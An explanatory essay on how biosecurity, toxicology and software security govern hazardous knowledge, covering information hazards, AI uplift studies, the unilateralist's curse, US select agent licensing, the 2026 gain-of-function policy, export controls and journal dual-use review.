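# How toxicology, virology and computer security share dangerous knowledge, and what AI assistants could adopt

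## What makes knowledge dangerous, and why professions still share it

Toxicologists, virologists and computer security researchers work with knowledge that can do serious harm if misused. Each profession has rules and procedures, called *gates* here, that determine who gets such knowledge, in what form and when. Gates include licences, manuscript reviews, closed mailing lists and agreed delays. Companies that run AI assistants now constantly have to make similar decisions, because both members of these professions and people who merely claim to be members bring questions to the assistants.

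Professionals in all three fields need dangerous knowledge for ordinary work, though a poisoner, a bioterrorist or an intruder would want the same knowledge. An emergency doctor with an unconscious patient and an empty bottle must find out what the substance does to the body and what treats it. In Britain, frontline health staff can turn to the National Poisons Information Service, which advises on both accidental and intentional poisonings. To judge whether bird flu from a poultry farm has moved closer to spreading among people, a virologist needs to know which mutations matter. Someone who defends a company's network and learns of a flaw in a program the company runs must check whether an attacker could exploit it there or whether the repair can wait.

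### Dual use and information hazards

Knowledge is *dual use* when it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Life scientists took up the term in earnest after the anthrax letters of 2001. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* recounts that governments, led by the United States, then began to ask whether the results of beneficial research could also help an attacker. American rules define a narrower class, dual-use research of concern (DURC), whose results someone could directly misapply to do serious harm.

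The label is of limited use for sorting safe facts from dangerous ones. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that biology has no clear line between the two. Textbooks explain how common medicines work, yet that knowledge could help someone who wants to defeat them. An alarming result may do good by prompting protective work. The hazard also depends on who learns the fact, since one that is dangerous in the hands of a state with laboratories may be useless to a lone terrorist who cannot act on it.

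The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Harm from lies and propaganda is a separate problem. Three of the several forms Bostrom describes matter for gates. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a weapon blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, and sometimes a well-prepared developer needs only to learn that something is possible. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous possibility that was already public.

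The attention hazard remains even when information is already on the internet. Bostrom argues that an attacker faces an enormous search through possible ways of doing harm, and that experts who discuss the worst ones shorten it. Lewis and colleagues cite a case in which American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme. Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale when a Canadian team recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) describes how the press then spelled out the implications to a far larger audience than the scientific paper would have reached.

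Clumsy attempts to suppress information also draw attention to it, because they show that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues conclude that imposing secrecy late, during a public row, can be worse than either early restraint or publication.

### Why written facts often do not confer a capability

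Someone who has read a protocol cannot necessarily carry it out. *Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to convey in writing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the historical case for its importance in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Soviet institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the plant needed five years to produce the weapon. Its staff closed the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took another three years.

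Some of the missing skill is held by individuals, who may not know they have it. Some is held by a team and is lost when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that AI advice does not remove the barrier, because even flawless instructions are still text, and a beginner cannot tell them from faulty ones.

Other biosecurity researchers think this reassurance is overstated. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak place laboratory skills on a scale from routine techniques, which people learn in weeks, to diagnosing unfamiliar failures, which takes years to learn. They argue that the simplest routes to harm require only routine techniques. Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that AI models can put into words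 much of what a developer needs to succeed. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley means a finished weapon, with production, storage and delivery all working, whereas Jia and colleagues ask what it takes to produce a pathogen.

Experiments have also tested how much AI helps novices with biology, with mixed results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to eight weeks of laboratory work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group nonetheless got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. For biology tasks done entirely at a computer, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on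 Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

A reanalysis of the laboratory trial weakens the two results as evidence that hands-on skill is the obstacle. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one of the tasks, which 12 people in the AI group completed. The original coding suggested that 56 people had started lab work with a workable plan, but from the notebooks they counted 29. Bad advice from the models partly explains the difference, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Tacit knowledge therefore does provide protection, but how much is uncertain, and a trial of mid-2025 models is weak evidence of how much remains.

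### Why openness helps defenders more in some fields

Professions share hazardous knowledge because defenders can learn from it too. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a way to compare what attackers and defenders gain from a publication. An attacker gains only if they can apply the knowledge and probably would not have found it without help. Publication therefore most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. Who falls in this zone depends on the form of the publication. People with hardly any expertise can use ready-made attack code, while a general insight mainly helps skilled people.

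Defenders face the same two conditions and two more. A remedy has to exist, and it has to reach everyone who needs it.

By this test, software flaws are well suited to sharing. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Flaws are also common and comparatively easy to find, so an attacker may well discover the same one independently, and keeping it secret for long gives little protection. The finder therefore customarily tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or a deadline, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Companies that run the vulnerable program need the details too, since a vague warning does not show whether their own systems are open to attack.

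Biological hazards often fail the first extra condition of the test. Nobody has managed to make a vaccine for some viruses, such as HIV, which Shevlane and Dafoe use as their example, and publishing more about how to produce such a virus would not give the public a defence. The case for openness is stronger when a vaccine or treatment can arrive in reasonable time.

One field's publishing customs may not suit another, as a case involving mechanical locks shows. In 2003 a researcher with a computer security background published a method for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The researcher said there was no simple and fully effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Publishing such a flaw was normal in software, where a fix can be distributed as an update, but mechanical locks can't be fixed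 that way.

This comparison gives each field a sensible default, but some cases in biology go against that field's default. In 2011 two teams reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between mammals, and an American advisory board recommended against publishing the papers. Supporters of publication replied that people who monitor wild strains need to know which mutations to look for. Lewis and colleagues point out that if nature counts as one of the attackers, withholding the results helps nature.

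In 2013, researchers reported finding a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution. This limited the number of groups that could work on a countermeasure. It also delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than feared. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked.

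### The unilateralist's curse

Even a profession that knows its proper default has to decide who applies it. Suppose ten conscientious researchers independently hold the same secret, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, and any of them can publish alone. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty researchers, it is about 64%.

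Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The chance that at least one of *N* holders errs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is each holder's chance of erring. In their model, the errors are honest. Each holder's estimate of the value of publishing equals the true value plus a random error, and a holder publishes if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic holder therefore decides for everyone. If the true harm equals one standard deviation of the error, the chance of a mistaken release is about half with only four holders.

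Their remedies are to share reasoning before acting, to demand stronger grounds when many others could act, or to leave the decision to the group. In the example, each of the ten people would have to cut their error rate from 5% to about 0.5% to bring the risk that at least one of them errs down to 5%. Under a majority vote, the group errs only if six or more make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about three in a million if their errors are independent. But colleagues share training and incentives, and if all ten would err together, the vote leaves the risk at 5%.

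Bostrom and colleagues mention journals' screening of manuscripts as something that may lift the curse, but it can do so only if journals act together. An author rejected by one journal can try the next, so a rule meant to restrain individual researchers may only leave individual editors to decide alone instead. The curse can also affect the decision to do the research, before there is a manuscript to screen. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), the horsepox team wanted to show that a laboratory could make the virus, and hoped the work would eventually lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether one team had pursued work that ought to be left alone. It is harder to establish whether the work or its publication was a mistake. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*,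 judged that such work would remain technically difficult even after the paper appeared, which limits misuse by some kinds of attacker.

Even the principle's proposers, Bostrom and colleagues, concede that much progress came from mavericks, and that a rule of deferring to one's peers would probably have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on that concession. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues instead that people who hold dangerous knowledge largely avoid the problem if they allow for their own fallibility. Both objections have some force, but the Ellsberg example applies poorly to pathogens. Voters could act on what Ellsberg released, but the public can do very little with a method for making a virus, and nobody can withdraw the method once it is released.

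Adding checkpoints is not automatically the careful choice, because each one can also block useful work. If ten reviewers each have a veto and a 5% chance of wrongly condemning a useful paper, they will block it about 40% of the time.

### What a gate can act on

Shevlane and Dafoe note that disclosures differ in what they contain, who receives them and when. Professions can control all three. They also intervene before anything is disclosed, by deciding who may do hazardous work and which work may go ahead.

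| Object of the gate | What someone has to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Is this individual fit to have the knowledge? | A licence to work with a dangerous pathogen |
| Project | Should this work go ahead? | Review of an experiment before it starts |
| Content | Which details should be left out? | An editor asks for cuts to a manuscript |
| Circle of recipients | How far may the information travel? | A mailing list whose members may not forward messages |
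| Time of release | When may others know? | A delay while a software maker writes a patch |

Each of them has a weakness. Cutting content does not help when the idea alone is enough to cause harm. A delay protects people only if somebody uses it to build a defence, so it suits software better than an untreatable virus. A smaller circle weakens the unilateralist's curse, since the chance that someone publishes in the example above falls from 40% to 14% with only three holders, but it also leaves fewer people to notice an error, as with the botulinum toxin. Project review comes early enough to prevent hazardous knowledge from being created, but reviewers must predict what an experiment will find. Checks on the person, which Lewis and colleagues suggest as one middle way between openness and secrecy, can establish an applicant's identity and training far more easily than their intentions.

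## Licensing people, laboratories and experiments

The United States uses one licensing scheme to check the people, buildings and projects that involve the pathogens and toxins it considers most dangerous, known as *select agents*. Any laboratory that wants to keep, use or transfer one must register with the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs the programme with the Department of Agriculture.

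### From the list to the certificate

Licensing starts from lists of pathogens and toxins. The health department's list had 44 entries in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, including the anthrax and plague bacteria, the Ebola and smallpox viruses, and ricin. The Department of Agriculture keeps further lists for animal and plant diseases. Officials must review all the lists every two years.

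A university laboratory that wants to study the plague bacterium sends the Federal Select Agent Program a form describing the building, the agent, the planned work and the people who will do it. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which covers one location, the named agents and the described activities for at most three years. The scientists need further approval if they later want to use another room or change the aim of the work. The programme approved 960 such amendments in 2024. New applicants can wait years. One of the seven laboratories that the programme admitted in 2024 had applied in 2019.

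The university must also name a *responsible official* with the authority to enforce the rules. The official must be physically present on site, not just reachable by telephone, and must make sure someone inspects every registered room at least once a year. When a staff member loses access, the official must immediately tell the government and explain why.

### Checking the people

Everyone who will be able to get hold of the bacterium needs a *security risk assessment*. The name suggests a judgement of character, but the assessment is an electronic records search by an FBI unit, the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group. The unit looks for grounds that U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* lays down. The law bars anyone who:

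- is under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, or has a conviction for one
- is a fugitive from justice
- uses controlled drugs unlawfully
- is in the United States unlawfully
- has a formal ruling of mental incapacity or a commitment to a mental institution on record
- is a citizen of a country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident, or acts for such a country's government
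- left the armed forces with a dishonourable discharge
- belongs to a terrorist organisation or acts for one.

Officials may also refuse anyone whom a police or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts up to three years, and people can appeal a refusal.

In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and turned away only 18 people. Seven of them were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions, three used drugs unlawfully, one was under indictment and one had a mental-health ruling on record. Nobody was turned away for links to terrorism. Four of the 18 appealed, and all lost. The low number of refusals could mean that the check deters dangerous people from applying, or that few would apply anyway.

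Anyone given access to the plague bacterium must pass a further check, because it is a Tier 1 agent. HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) created this top tier for agents that combine the greatest risk of deliberate misuse with the potential for mass casualties or devastating economic damage. Employers must judge whether a person is suitable before giving them access to a Tier 1 agent, and must keep assessing them afterwards. About half of all registered laboratories (119 of 230) held a Tier 1 registration in 2024.

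Employers largely choose what to assess, since the regulations require a procedure but specify little of its content. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* recommends judging the "whole person". It suggests that employers confirm degrees, ask former colleagues about the applicant's honesty and stability, and hold an interview. Applicants should get some credit for volunteering an old offence, while trying to hide one should count against them. For supervisors, the guidance also suggests exit interviews with people who used to work for them. After approval, staff must report their own problems and worrying behaviour by colleagues. The program intends this reporting to catch insiders whom an entry check would miss, either because outsiders coerce or manipulate them or because they change after a personal crisis.

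Buildings that hold Tier 1 agents need at least three security barriers and an intrusion alarm. Those that hold smallpox also need a fourth barrier, guards on site at all times and a Top Secret clearance for anyone who enters unescorted.

### What vetting missed in the anthrax case

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked for two decades at the US Army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland, helped develop anthrax vaccines and held a security clearance. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence.

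Doubts about the attribution remain. The FBI traced the spores to a flask in Ivins's charge and then ruled out the other people who could have used it. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues did not believe he could have prepared the material unnoticed. The FBI had also spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government eventually cleared and paid a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

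A panel led by a psychiatrist read Ivins's medical records with a federal court's permission. It reported in 2011 that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a clearance, and that the Army could have learned this if anyone had followed up. The panel accepted the FBI's view of who sent the letters, but its finding about the records is a serious criticism of the vetting even if the FBI was wrong.

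The present rules would not necessarily have done better. In 2001 laboratories had to register only if they shipped select agents, and the FBI records check did not yet exist. But Ivins had no conviction, and seeing a psychiatrist voluntarily does not disqualify anyone. He kept his access until late 2007, more than four years after the checks began. The suitability assessment for Tier 1 agents comes closer to covering the kind of evidence the panel described, but it works only if colleagues report what they notice and the employer acts on it.

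Stricter screening can flag many harmless people because so few of those screened are dangerous. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to work with select agents. If one of them intended harm, and a psychological screen caught 90% of such people while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 89 harmless people and still have a 10% chance of missing the dangerous one. An employer could reasonably look more closely at someone who was flagged, but could hardly justify dismissing them on that result alone.

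### Inventories, inspections and penalties

Because vetting can fail, the rules also require laboratories to track the material. The plague laboratory must record what it has in long-term storage, where it came from, who took it out and when they put it back. It must also log everyone who enters the rooms, and audit the affected stocks in full when a lead scientist arrives or leaves, when a collection moves, and after any theft or loss. Such records work better for toxins than for living microbes, because microbes multiply.

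Government inspectors may turn up without notice. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, taking an average of 19 working days per report. Full annual figures take longer to appear. In July 2026, the newest edition listed on CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* page covered 2024.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered laboratories and other organisations at year end | 226 | 230 |
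| People with approval | 8,599 | 8,902 |
| People denied access | 17 | 18 |
| Inspections | 197 | 196 |
| Reported thefts | 0 | 0 |
| Reported losses | 8 | 9 |
| Reported releases | 215 | 273 |

Most of the incidents were less serious than the terms "loss" and "release" suggest. Eight of the nine losses in 2024 were record-keeping errors, such as failing to note that a vial had been used up, and the laboratory found the missing material in the ninth case. Releases include needlesticks and spills inside the building. Unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that handled a patient's sample before knowing what was in it, reported 190 of the 273. Nobody fell ill from a release in 2024, though the Federal Select Agent Program recorded one sick worker the year before.

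The programme also states that no worker in a regulated laboratory has died from work with select agents since it began in 2003. That record leaves out exempt agents. In 2009 a University of Chicago researcher died of an infection with a weakened strain of plague, which the government had exempted because it judged that the strain did not pose a severe threat. The figures also come mostly from the laboratories themselves. They are decent evidence about accidents but weak evidence on whether licensing has prevented an attack.

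Laboratories that break the rules can lose their registration or pay civil fines, though the programme suspended or revoked no registrations in 2024. Knowingly keeping a select agent without registration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, as is passing one to a person whom the sender has reason to believe is unregistered. The maximum is ten years for a person in one of the barred categories. Unauthorised possession of smallpox carries a sentence of at least 25 years.

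For some years, one of these offences had a gap because Congress had tied it to numbered sections of the regulations, which the health department later renumbered. A 2019 report by the U.S. House of Representatives traces the changing references. The mismatch came to light when a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge against a man accused of possessing ricin, because ricin was now listed in a section that the statute did not cite. Congress corrected the reference in 2019.

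### Possession, not knowledge

These rules all control physical material. Under the regulations, a person has "access" if they possess a select agent or can gain possession of it. HHS's *FSAP Security Risk Assessments FAQs* therefore say that people who can open a freezer of stored agents need approval, even if the laboratory never experiments on the agents. Someone who failed the FBI check may still read any published paper on plague, attend lectures about it and discuss it with a specialist.

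Licensing distinguishes sharply between materials and information, even when the two are closely related. DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious select agent virus requires a licence, as does the virus itself, but the virus's written genetic sequence does not. Laboratories must protect some information, mainly files and passwords that would help an intruder reach the stocks.

A select agent approval is therefore weak evidence for an AI developer deciding whom to give verified access, a less restricted service for vetted users. It shows that the FBI found no disqualifying record and that a registered laboratory wanted the person to handle a particular agent. No official has considered what the person should be allowed to know. Many people with good reasons to ask about plague, including most doctors, will never need the approval.

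The rules contain two lighter arrangements for people outside the scheme. A hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample does not need to register if it reports the finding and destroys the agent or hands it over, usually within seven days. Laboratories filed 1,484 such reports in 2024. Suppliers of toxins in quantities too small to require registration must still identify the recipient, record the recipient's legitimate need and report anything suspicious. In both cases the government accepts a weaker initial check in exchange for a record it can examine later.

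### Reviewing the experiment

A licensed scientist with a properly secured agent might still propose an experiment that makes the agent more dangerous. The select agent rules require advance approval for only three kinds of experiment, known as restricted experiments: giving an agent resistance to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control, constructing genes for the most lethal toxins, and combining parts of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. The select agent programme received two requests in 2024 and approved both.

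For other experiments, the government has relied on conditions on its funding. Its 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern directed federal agencies to look for seven kinds of risky result in work with 15 listed agents. A 2014 policy made universities and other institutions responsible for reviewing such work. In 2017 the White House added guidance on experiments that might create or enhance a pathogen able to cause a pandemic. As the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) explains, none of these measures had the force of law. Institutions complied because they could lose their grants, and privately funded research was mostly not covered.

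A May 2024 policy merged the two strands and covered more research, but it never took effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that institutions had prepared for it to start on 6 May 2025, but an executive order on 5 May required officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. On 7 May, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function" work.

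The replacement took more than a year. U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July and came out on 28 July. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by a test in two parts. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

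1. making a biological agent's effects more harmful
2. disrupting immunity to it or weakening a vaccine against it
3. making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

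The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Under the policy, these include damage to public health, farming, the economy, security or the environment, and can include an information hazard.

Scientists applying for federal money must state in writing whether their proposal meets, or might meet, the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution weigh the risks and benefits. A proposal in line for funding then goes to a single national review body, which has 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in urgent cases. The policy describes this body as an independent third party, although federal agencies set it up and officials sit on it. It must make sure the project does not meet the definition. Researchers can change an experiment so that it no longer does, but work that still meets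 the definition is not allowed even with extra precautions.

Scientists whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop it at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to report it or report it falsely, they and their institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which applicants declare that the rules do not apply to them.

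U.S. agencies cannot fund life-science research in a "country of concern", or by a person or institution of concern elsewhere abroad, even if the subject is harmless. For other research abroad, an agency must judge whether the project could pose a threat and whether the institution can supervise it to U.S. standards.

The ban has two large gaps. It does not cover privately funded research because, as the policy acknowledges, that would require a new law. Institutions that take federal life-science money must still review their privately funded projects and report the risky ones. Research done entirely on computers, including the design of new biological agents, is also allowed unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The rules apply once someone proposes to produce the designed agent.

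### A list or a test of consequences

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the main change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. The select agent list remains in force, so American scientists now work under both approaches.

Lists can burden ordinary research for years, and they also fall behind events. SARS spread around the world in 2003, but regulators did not add its virus to the select agent list until 2012. Horsepox was not on the list when the Canadian team recreated the virus. As for the burden on research, the three most commonly registered agents on CDC's side of the programme in 2024 were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people often catch from animals. A revision dated December 2024 removed all three. APHIS's *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service December 17, 2024* (2024)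 records the agriculture department's part in that revision.

The new test would cover a horsepox project under its seventh outcome if reviewers judged the potential consequences serious enough. It would not have stopped the actual project, because the team worked in Canada and an American drug company paid for the work.

A list offers certainty, because a laboratory manager can check in a minute whether an agent is on it, and a prosecutor can prove that it was. The consequence test relies on prediction. A result counts as potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which the policy does not quantify. For example, a virologist might adapt a human virus to mice to test a vaccine, a common step in such research. The work changes which species the virus infects, so whether it is routine or forbidden depends entirely on how bad the reviewers think the consequences could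 be, and two careful committees could reach opposite answers.

A test like this suits grant decisions, where officials can ask questions and request changes before work begins, but it would be a poor basis for sending someone to prison.

### The dispute over the ban

The government argues that the possible benefits of some experiments do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do them anywhere. It also says the policy still allows for vaccines, treatments and international collaboration. But the policy contains no estimate of how much risk the banned work posed.

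Infectious-disease specialists object mainly to its breadth. According to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the American Society for Microbiology warns that stopping research in several of the defined categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, argues that preventing infections requires studying the most threatening pathogens. Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, asks what gap another oversight committee would fill.

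Doran's question is a good one, because private research was the clearest gap in the old system and the new committee does not review it. The objection about breadth is harder to judge until the committee has decided some cases. If it interprets "societal consequences" narrowly, much ordinary work on vaccines and drug resistance will pass. Scientists may still avoid such work if they can't tell in advance whether it will pass, especially when a mistake could cost them five years of funding.

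Delays in setting up reviews have already held up research. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, projects flagged since the 2025 order would stay paused until agencies had issued guidance and the review body existed. The policy gave agencies 120 days to issue the guidance in one passage and 180 in another. Even with the shorter deadline, some projects would have waited about a year and a half for a decision on whether they were dangerous.

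### Export controls on know-how

Unlike the select agent rules, export controls restrict knowledge. The Commerce Department's regulations cover many pathogens and toxins, and "technology", meaning the information someone needs to develop or produce a controlled item. An American company may need a licence to email such information abroad. It may also need one to explain it to a foreign employee in its own building, which the regulations treat as an export to that employee's country. Whether it needs one depends on the information and the country. Several dozen governments coordinate their control lists through an informal body, the Australia Group.

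Most academic biology is exempt from the regulations, which do not apply to information that is already public or to results of *fundamental research* that the researchers intend to publish. Research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish and share such results widely and the researchers have accepted no restrictions on them for commercial or national-security reasons. The principle goes back to a 1985 presidential directive, under which the government should classify research that it needs to keep secret and not restrict the results of other research.

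Oddly, the exemption means that a scientist who plans to publish a finding needs no licence, while a company that wants to share an unpublished production method with one trusted partner abroad may need one. This makes some sense, because a control can still work on information that is not yet public, and the production know-how that firms keep to themselves resembles what the Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk lacked. But the exemption leaves hazardous results uncontrolled when scientists want to publish them. It can even discourage caution, because a university that agrees to withhold details for security reasons may lose the exemption for those details.

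European rules contain a similar exception for basic scientific research, but its scope is open to dispute. In 2012, for example, the Dutch government insisted on an export licence before one of the H5N1 bird flu papers could go to an American journal.

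## How journals review papers that could be misused

When research needs no licence, a journal's editors are often the last people who can ask for changes before it becomes public. In 2003 a group of editors tried to agree on how to use that position. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes many microbiology journals, took a leading role in bringing editors and scientists together at the National Academy of Sciences. Park, in *New standards for publication of sensitive research*, reported that 32 editors released the resulting statement in Denver that February. Nightingale, in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, calls it an important influence on the field.

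*Dual dual-use research of concern* summarises the principles. Papers must contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work. Worry about misuse is legitimate, so journals should set up procedures for reviewing risky manuscripts. If the potential harm of publishing outweighs the potential benefit to society, editors should consider changing the paper or rejecting it.

These principles conflict when another laboratory would need the dangerous details to repeat the work. The statement gives editors no method for weighing one against the other, and nobody is required to follow it. Ron Atlas, then ASM's president, asked all journals to take part because no country could do this alone. Thirteen years later, Harris (2016), a security researcher testifying to a National Academies committee, could identify only a few publishers with their own policies.

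### One manuscript at the American Society for Microbiology

ASM has one of the more thorough procedures. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) reports that software searches every manuscript sent to ASM's journals for words and phrases of concern, including the names on the health department's select agent list. Plague is on that list, so the software would flag a paper on why some plague bacteria survive an antibiotic.

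People also check each manuscript against questions about its potential for misuse. According to Science Editor, ASM's review forms include checkboxes for this, and if a referee ticks one, the editor gets an alert and joins the decision. A keyword search needs this kind of backup because it matches a great deal of routine work on listed microbes and can miss a worrying paper about a microbe that is not listed, as horsepox was not.

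At journals run by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), a flagged paper goes to the editor-in-chief, who may pass it to ASM's Responsible Publications Committee. According to ASM (2022), the committee was formed by former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the panel of outside experts that advises the US government on dual-use research. ASM therefore has in-house reviewers whom most journals could not easily find.

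The editors could then publish the plague paper as it stands, publish it with an editorial explaining why, ask the authors to cut something, or refuse it. Gordon and colleagues report that by early 2023 ASM's 16 journals had not rejected or redacted any manuscript over dual-use concerns, though they had published some with editorials. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes editors at other journals who nearly always published disputed virus papers in full, usually after asking the authors to say more about their safety and security precautions. The plague paper would therefore probably be published in full, with more detail about precautions.

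The zero covers only the last step, so it leaves out any papers caught at earlier steps and any sentences that authors quietly removed after a phone call.

Springer Nature, a much broader commercial publisher, sets out its policy in *Dual Use Research of Concern*. Its editors may take expert advice or send a manuscript for a separate peer review that deals only with the risk of misuse. Authors whose study falls under rules on dual-use research should disclose this, name the authority that approved the work and give the approval's reference number. The policy also covers chemical and nuclear threats, which a search for microbes would not find.

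The two publishers differ most in how they identify papers of concern. ASM checks every manuscript, whereas Springer Nature's policy describes no universal screen and depends on an editor noticing a problem or an author declaring one. Once a problem has been found, Springer Nature's written policy is the stricter of the two. If the risk outweighs the benefit, it will decline the paper, and it may correct, retract or remove one it has already published. Removal doesn't delete the copies readers have saved, and it reveals which paper to look for. Springer Nature expects to find that the risks outweigh the benefits only very rarely.

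### The bird flu papers

Editors can also face a manuscript that the government has sent to its own advisers. The NSABB had reviewed only six manuscripts by July 2016, according to a National Institutes of Health list in Harris's testimony.

| Manuscripts | Received | The board's advice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus | September 2005 | Publish, with more about the public-health benefits and an editorial | Published |
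| One on genetic variation in smallpox virus | November 2005 | Publish, with added context on safety and benefits | Published |
| One on an anthrax vaccine | November 2011 | Fix scientific weaknesses, which would probably remove the concern | Published |
| Two on H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals | November 2011 | Withhold key details; four months later, publish revised versions | Published |

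Only the H5N1 papers led the board to recommend withholding anything. One came from Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and the other from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States. In November 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the mutations and the experimental details that would let someone repeat the work. It also wanted the researchers to explain the purpose of the research, its possible benefits and the precautions they had taken. *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013) explains that the board believed someone could misuse the mutation data with grave consequences, and saw no immediate public benefit large enough to justify the risk.

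The board still wanted people with a certifiable need to know to see the full papers, so someone had to decide who qualified. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* recounts that one of the laboratories was in the Netherlands, one of the journals was international, and no authority was both able and willing to make those decisions.

American law offered no obvious compromise either. Classifying the H5N1 work was impractical because the scientists had done it in unclassified laboratories, and redacting it could bring the withheld details under export controls. Casadevall and colleagues write that after several months the board learned redaction was not feasible, because export rules and other factors required the journals to publish either all of the methods and results or none.

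Harris doubts that export licensing had to be an obstacle. A required licence can still be granted, and Harris thinks an application would give officials an orderly, legal way to decide who should receive the withheld part. That seems right for a handful of named recipients, but it would be slow for a flu surveillance network spread over dozens of countries, some of which might not accept that the US government should decide.

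Diplomacy made this worse because countries had agreed in 2011, after years of argument, on a framework for sharing samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. According to Harris, both the NSABB and the World Health Organization (WHO) worried that restricting the H5N1 results could jeopardise that agreement. Governments that share virus samples have an obvious interest in seeing what researchers learn from such viruses.

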